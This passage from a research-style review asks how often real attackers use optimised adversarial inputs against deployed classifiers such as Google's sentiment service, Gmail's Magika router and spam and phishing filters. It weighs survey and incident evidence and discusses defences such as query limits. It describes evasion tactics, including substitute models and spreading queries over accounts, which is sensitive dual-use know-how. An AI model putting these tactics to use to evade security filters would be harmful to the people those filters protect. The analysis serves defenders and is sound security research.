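Saxena mentions a test set of 1,000 samples but doesn't say how many were sent to Google. If all of them were, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 75% to 81%. Saxena's human judges gave 92% to 93% of altered texts the same label as the originals, but those texts came from an attack on a small recurrent network, so the result doesn't show how many of the successful attacks on Google were valid.

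This was close to a retest of TextBugger, which had access to scores from Google's service and fooled it on 86.9% of MR sentences by changing 3.8% of the words. The companies had told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problems in their next versions, but Google's service was still easy to fool with synonyms in 2020. There seems to be no later published retest of these services, so the figures may not describe the products of late 2026.

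### A test of Gmail's file router

Gmail uses a model called Magika, along with other checks, to identify an attachment's type and send it to a malware scanner for that type, much as the document router sorts documents. In a more recent test, *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) altered files in seven common formats without breaking them. Changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files. The attack used the model's gradients, which was possible because Google had published the same model that Gmail was running.

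The 90% applies to Magika alone. The paper reports only one successful attack on Gmail as a whole, in which the researchers, with Gmail's permission, sent a malicious PDF from one of their accounts to another. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus programs missed, and they removed its file extension because Gmail's other rules would otherwise have sent it to the PDF scanner. Without the extension, a real victim might have had trouble opening the file. Google has since deployed a hardened model, and even a well-equipped attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time against it.

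### Spam, copied scores and hidden text

Spammers were adapting to filters long before researchers attacked neural networks. By 2004 they were misspelling the words that filters looked for and padding messages with innocent ones. That year, Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest as a game. They wrote that a classifier's performance could degrade rapidly once an adversary learned to defeat it, and that the only remedy was to keep rebuilding it by hand. A spammer could evade a filter without a search program by sending a batch of messages to a few test accounts and rewording whatever failed to arrive.

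Hidden text is a newer form of padding. Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, reported in January 2025 that it had seen more hidden text in malicious email during the second half of 2024. Some senders hid irrelevant words in an email's code, and others added invisible characters. Talos illustrated the trend with individual emails, so the report doesn't show how often the trick works. In September 2025, Microsoft described a phishing campaign whose attachment disguised malicious code with invisible business terms, probably written by a language model. Microsoft said it had blocked the campaign, which it described as limited.

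The best-documented case of attackers copying a text filter was an exercise by researchers. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Proofpoint's email filter left its scores in the headers of the emails it processed. The researchers collected these scores by sending many emails through the filter. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, they then trained a copy of the model and used it to work out how to write malicious emails that the real filter would pass. Neither entry gives the number of emails or a success rate. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, a republished version of the ATLAS record, says the researchers worked for Silent Break Security and classes the case as an exercise, so it shows that a criminal could have copied the filter but is not evidence that any criminal did.

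Other ATLAS cases have the same limitation. For example, researchers trained a substitute model for Kaspersky's malware detector, and most of the files they altered using it evaded the real product. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews such "real-world" cases and argues that their actual risk is often limited. In some, academics carried out the attack without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to. In others, a real attacker would not have achieved their goal.

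A much simpler case in the catalogue does involve a criminal. A man used stolen identities to obtain fake driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs, then claimed unemployment benefits in California. The identity-checking service ID.me matched his selfies to the licences, and some of the claims went forward. The faces did match, so he didn't have to fool the face-matching model.

### What practitioners report

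In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given defences against optimised attacks a low priority. The team, which included people from industry, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

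Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, it gave uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, they found tricks known for decades. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* lists counts totaling 147 uses of such tricks, including 25 restyled company names, 23 blurred logos and 20 cropped ones. The pages evaded the model that compares their appearance with that of real brands, but other parts of the system caught them.

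The sample contains only pages that left the detector uncertain, which is an important gap. It would probably include attacks that stop as soon as the label flips, but it would miss those that push a page well past the decision boundary, as SEP-Attack does with text.

Skilled people can also do well without an optimisation program. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the first- and third-placed teams relied only on their knowledge of the field and used 320 and 608 queries respectively. The winners submitted their solution last and the third-placed team submitted first, so the number of queries was a poor measure of how long an attack took.

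In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)," which is more cautious than their title. Even attackers who don't compute gradients may still optimise, since programs such as TextFooler and LBA search for effective changes without them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, also says there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent confirmation.

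Surveys give a rough idea of which attacks staff have noticed. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Of these, 24 (17.3%) said that somebody had circumvented one of their AI-based systems, but only three (2.1%) described evasion. One reported spam from job applicants, and the other two reported errors in self-driving cars but doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

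The count could be too low, because nine of the 24 gave no usable details. If all nine had seen evasion, the share would be 8.6%. Another participant, answering a different question, described users who tried out comments to learn what triggered the company's spam and abuse filters, then shared what they found. This is black-box evasion testing by hand, but the three cases don't include it.

In *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) combined earlier reports with new ones and still had only 32 AI security incidents of all kinds. Many resulted from poor general security practices. Published reports often leave out so much about the company and its system that the attackers' motives are unclear.

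Little of this evidence is about fraud. About seven respondents to the 2022 survey (5%) worked in finance or insurance. There seems to be no newer public survey of how often banks or fraud teams encounter evasion.

### Query limits and how attackers get around them

Many laboratory attacks need more queries than a real system would allow. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners how many queries outsiders could make to their models:

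| Queries allowed | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| None | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | 15.6% |
| No answer | 19.1% |

An attack that takes 1,000 queries per input would therefore have been possible against about 24% of these systems, and one that takes 100 against about 29%. Most of the black-box attacks used for comparison in the survey needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and few participants reported a query limit in that range. The answers are not entirely consistent, because elsewhere in the survey 48.1% of participants said that outsiders could not query their model. The answers also cover every kind of AI system, and only 4.8% of participants worked in finance or insurance.

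A rate limit mainly slows the attacker down. At 20 queries a day, an attack that takes 110 queries, as TextDecepter's did, would need six days. An attacker with six accounts could finish it in one. The limit therefore works much better if new accounts are expensive. Suppose an account costs 2 euros and allows 20 queries before the service closes it. An attack with 1,000 queries needs 50 accounts and costs 100 euros. If checking each customer's identity raises the price of an account to 50 euros, the same attack costs 2,500 euros. That would deter someone who wants to disguise one complaint, but perhaps not a supplier who hopes to have a large credit note paid as an invoice.

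A service can also try to detect an attacker's search for an input that evades the classifier. Successive versions of an attacked text usually differ by only a word or two, and successive versions of a payment by a field or two, so the service can store a compact fingerprint of each submission and raise an alarm when many close variants arrive. If it compares only submissions from the same account, an attacker can spread the variants over several accounts. Comparing submissions across all accounts addresses this but causes more false alarms, because a supplier's monthly invoices are nearly identical and thousands of customers pay the same price for the same subscription. The service could avoid many of these false alarms by counting only groups of near-copies that received different labels.

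Attackers can respond by making larger changes between queries or mixing in unrelated submissions, but both make the search less efficient. The alarm also needs several variants to detect a pattern, so it won't stop an attack that succeeds on the third attempt.

Facebook's spam defence, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, combines several of these obstacles. Its first layers are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that depend on many queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer whose post disappears hours later can't easily tell which change would have kept it up.

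None of this stops an attacker who searches for evasive text on a substitute model and submits only the result. The defender then has to make a good substitute harder to build. According to PromptRiskDB, ATLAS's recommendations include restricting queries, obscuring the model's outputs and publishing less about the model.

Deploying a model that differs from any public version also helps, but only to a point. When Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika from a different random starting point, attacks prepared on one substitute succeeded 35% of the time with 10 changed bytes, compared with 90% when the attacker had the exact model. Attackers who trained more substitutes recovered much of the difference, and a bulk sender may need only a modest success rate.

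### Rare, unnecessary or unnoticed

Laboratory attacks often succeed more than 90% of the time, but the attackers in these records use simpler methods, such as blurring logos and wearing wigs. Optimised attacks could be rare, either because few people can carry them out or because easier methods work, or they could be common but unnoticed.

Most of the direct evidence suggests that optimised attacks are usually unnecessary. The nine sentiment services that Li and colleagues tested mislabelled between 16% and 46% of MR sentences before any attack. An attacker facing a classifier like that can send several ordinary versions of a message instead. The phishing competition suggests that expertise can replace an optimisation program even when the number of queries matters. Nasr and colleagues also accept that optimised attacks are rarely an attacker's easiest option, but they present Gmail as an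 exception because the model was public and fooling the router was easier than writing malware that the specialised scanners would miss.

The lack of reported cases is much weaker evidence that optimised attacks are rare. If victims recognised and publicly reported 1 in 100 of them, having no reports would be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with about 300 attacks. Nobody knows the real reporting rate, but it is probably low. An optimised attack may produce an email with one odd synonym or typo, which looks no different from a change made by hand. The search leaves traces only in the series of queries, which the company may not have kept and which a transfer attack doesn't produce. If the attack succeeds, the company will probably record it as ordinary missed spam or fraud.

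Many companies also weren't looking for attacks on their machine-learning systems. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* and found that most lacked the tools to detect or respond to such attacks.

A large wave of unnoticed attacks still seems unlikely, because a bank that suddenly missed many more frauds would investigate, whatever the cause. Unnoticed attacks are more likely to be few, or to cause losses too small to stand out from ordinary errors. Companies could partly test these guesses by planting optimised examples in their normal traffic and counting how many their staff recognise, or by searching their logs for near-copies submitted shortly before a known fraud.

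Most of the evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, so attackers may now use optimisation more than practitioners reported. Free libraries already automate the search for inputs that evade a classifier, and AI systems that can write and run code have reduced the skill needed to adapt these libraries. Better filters would also push attackers towards optimisation by blocking simpler tricks. Optimisation is most likely to be worthwhile where a single success is very valuable, the classifier seldom changes, and the attacker can see scores or obtain a close copy of the model.
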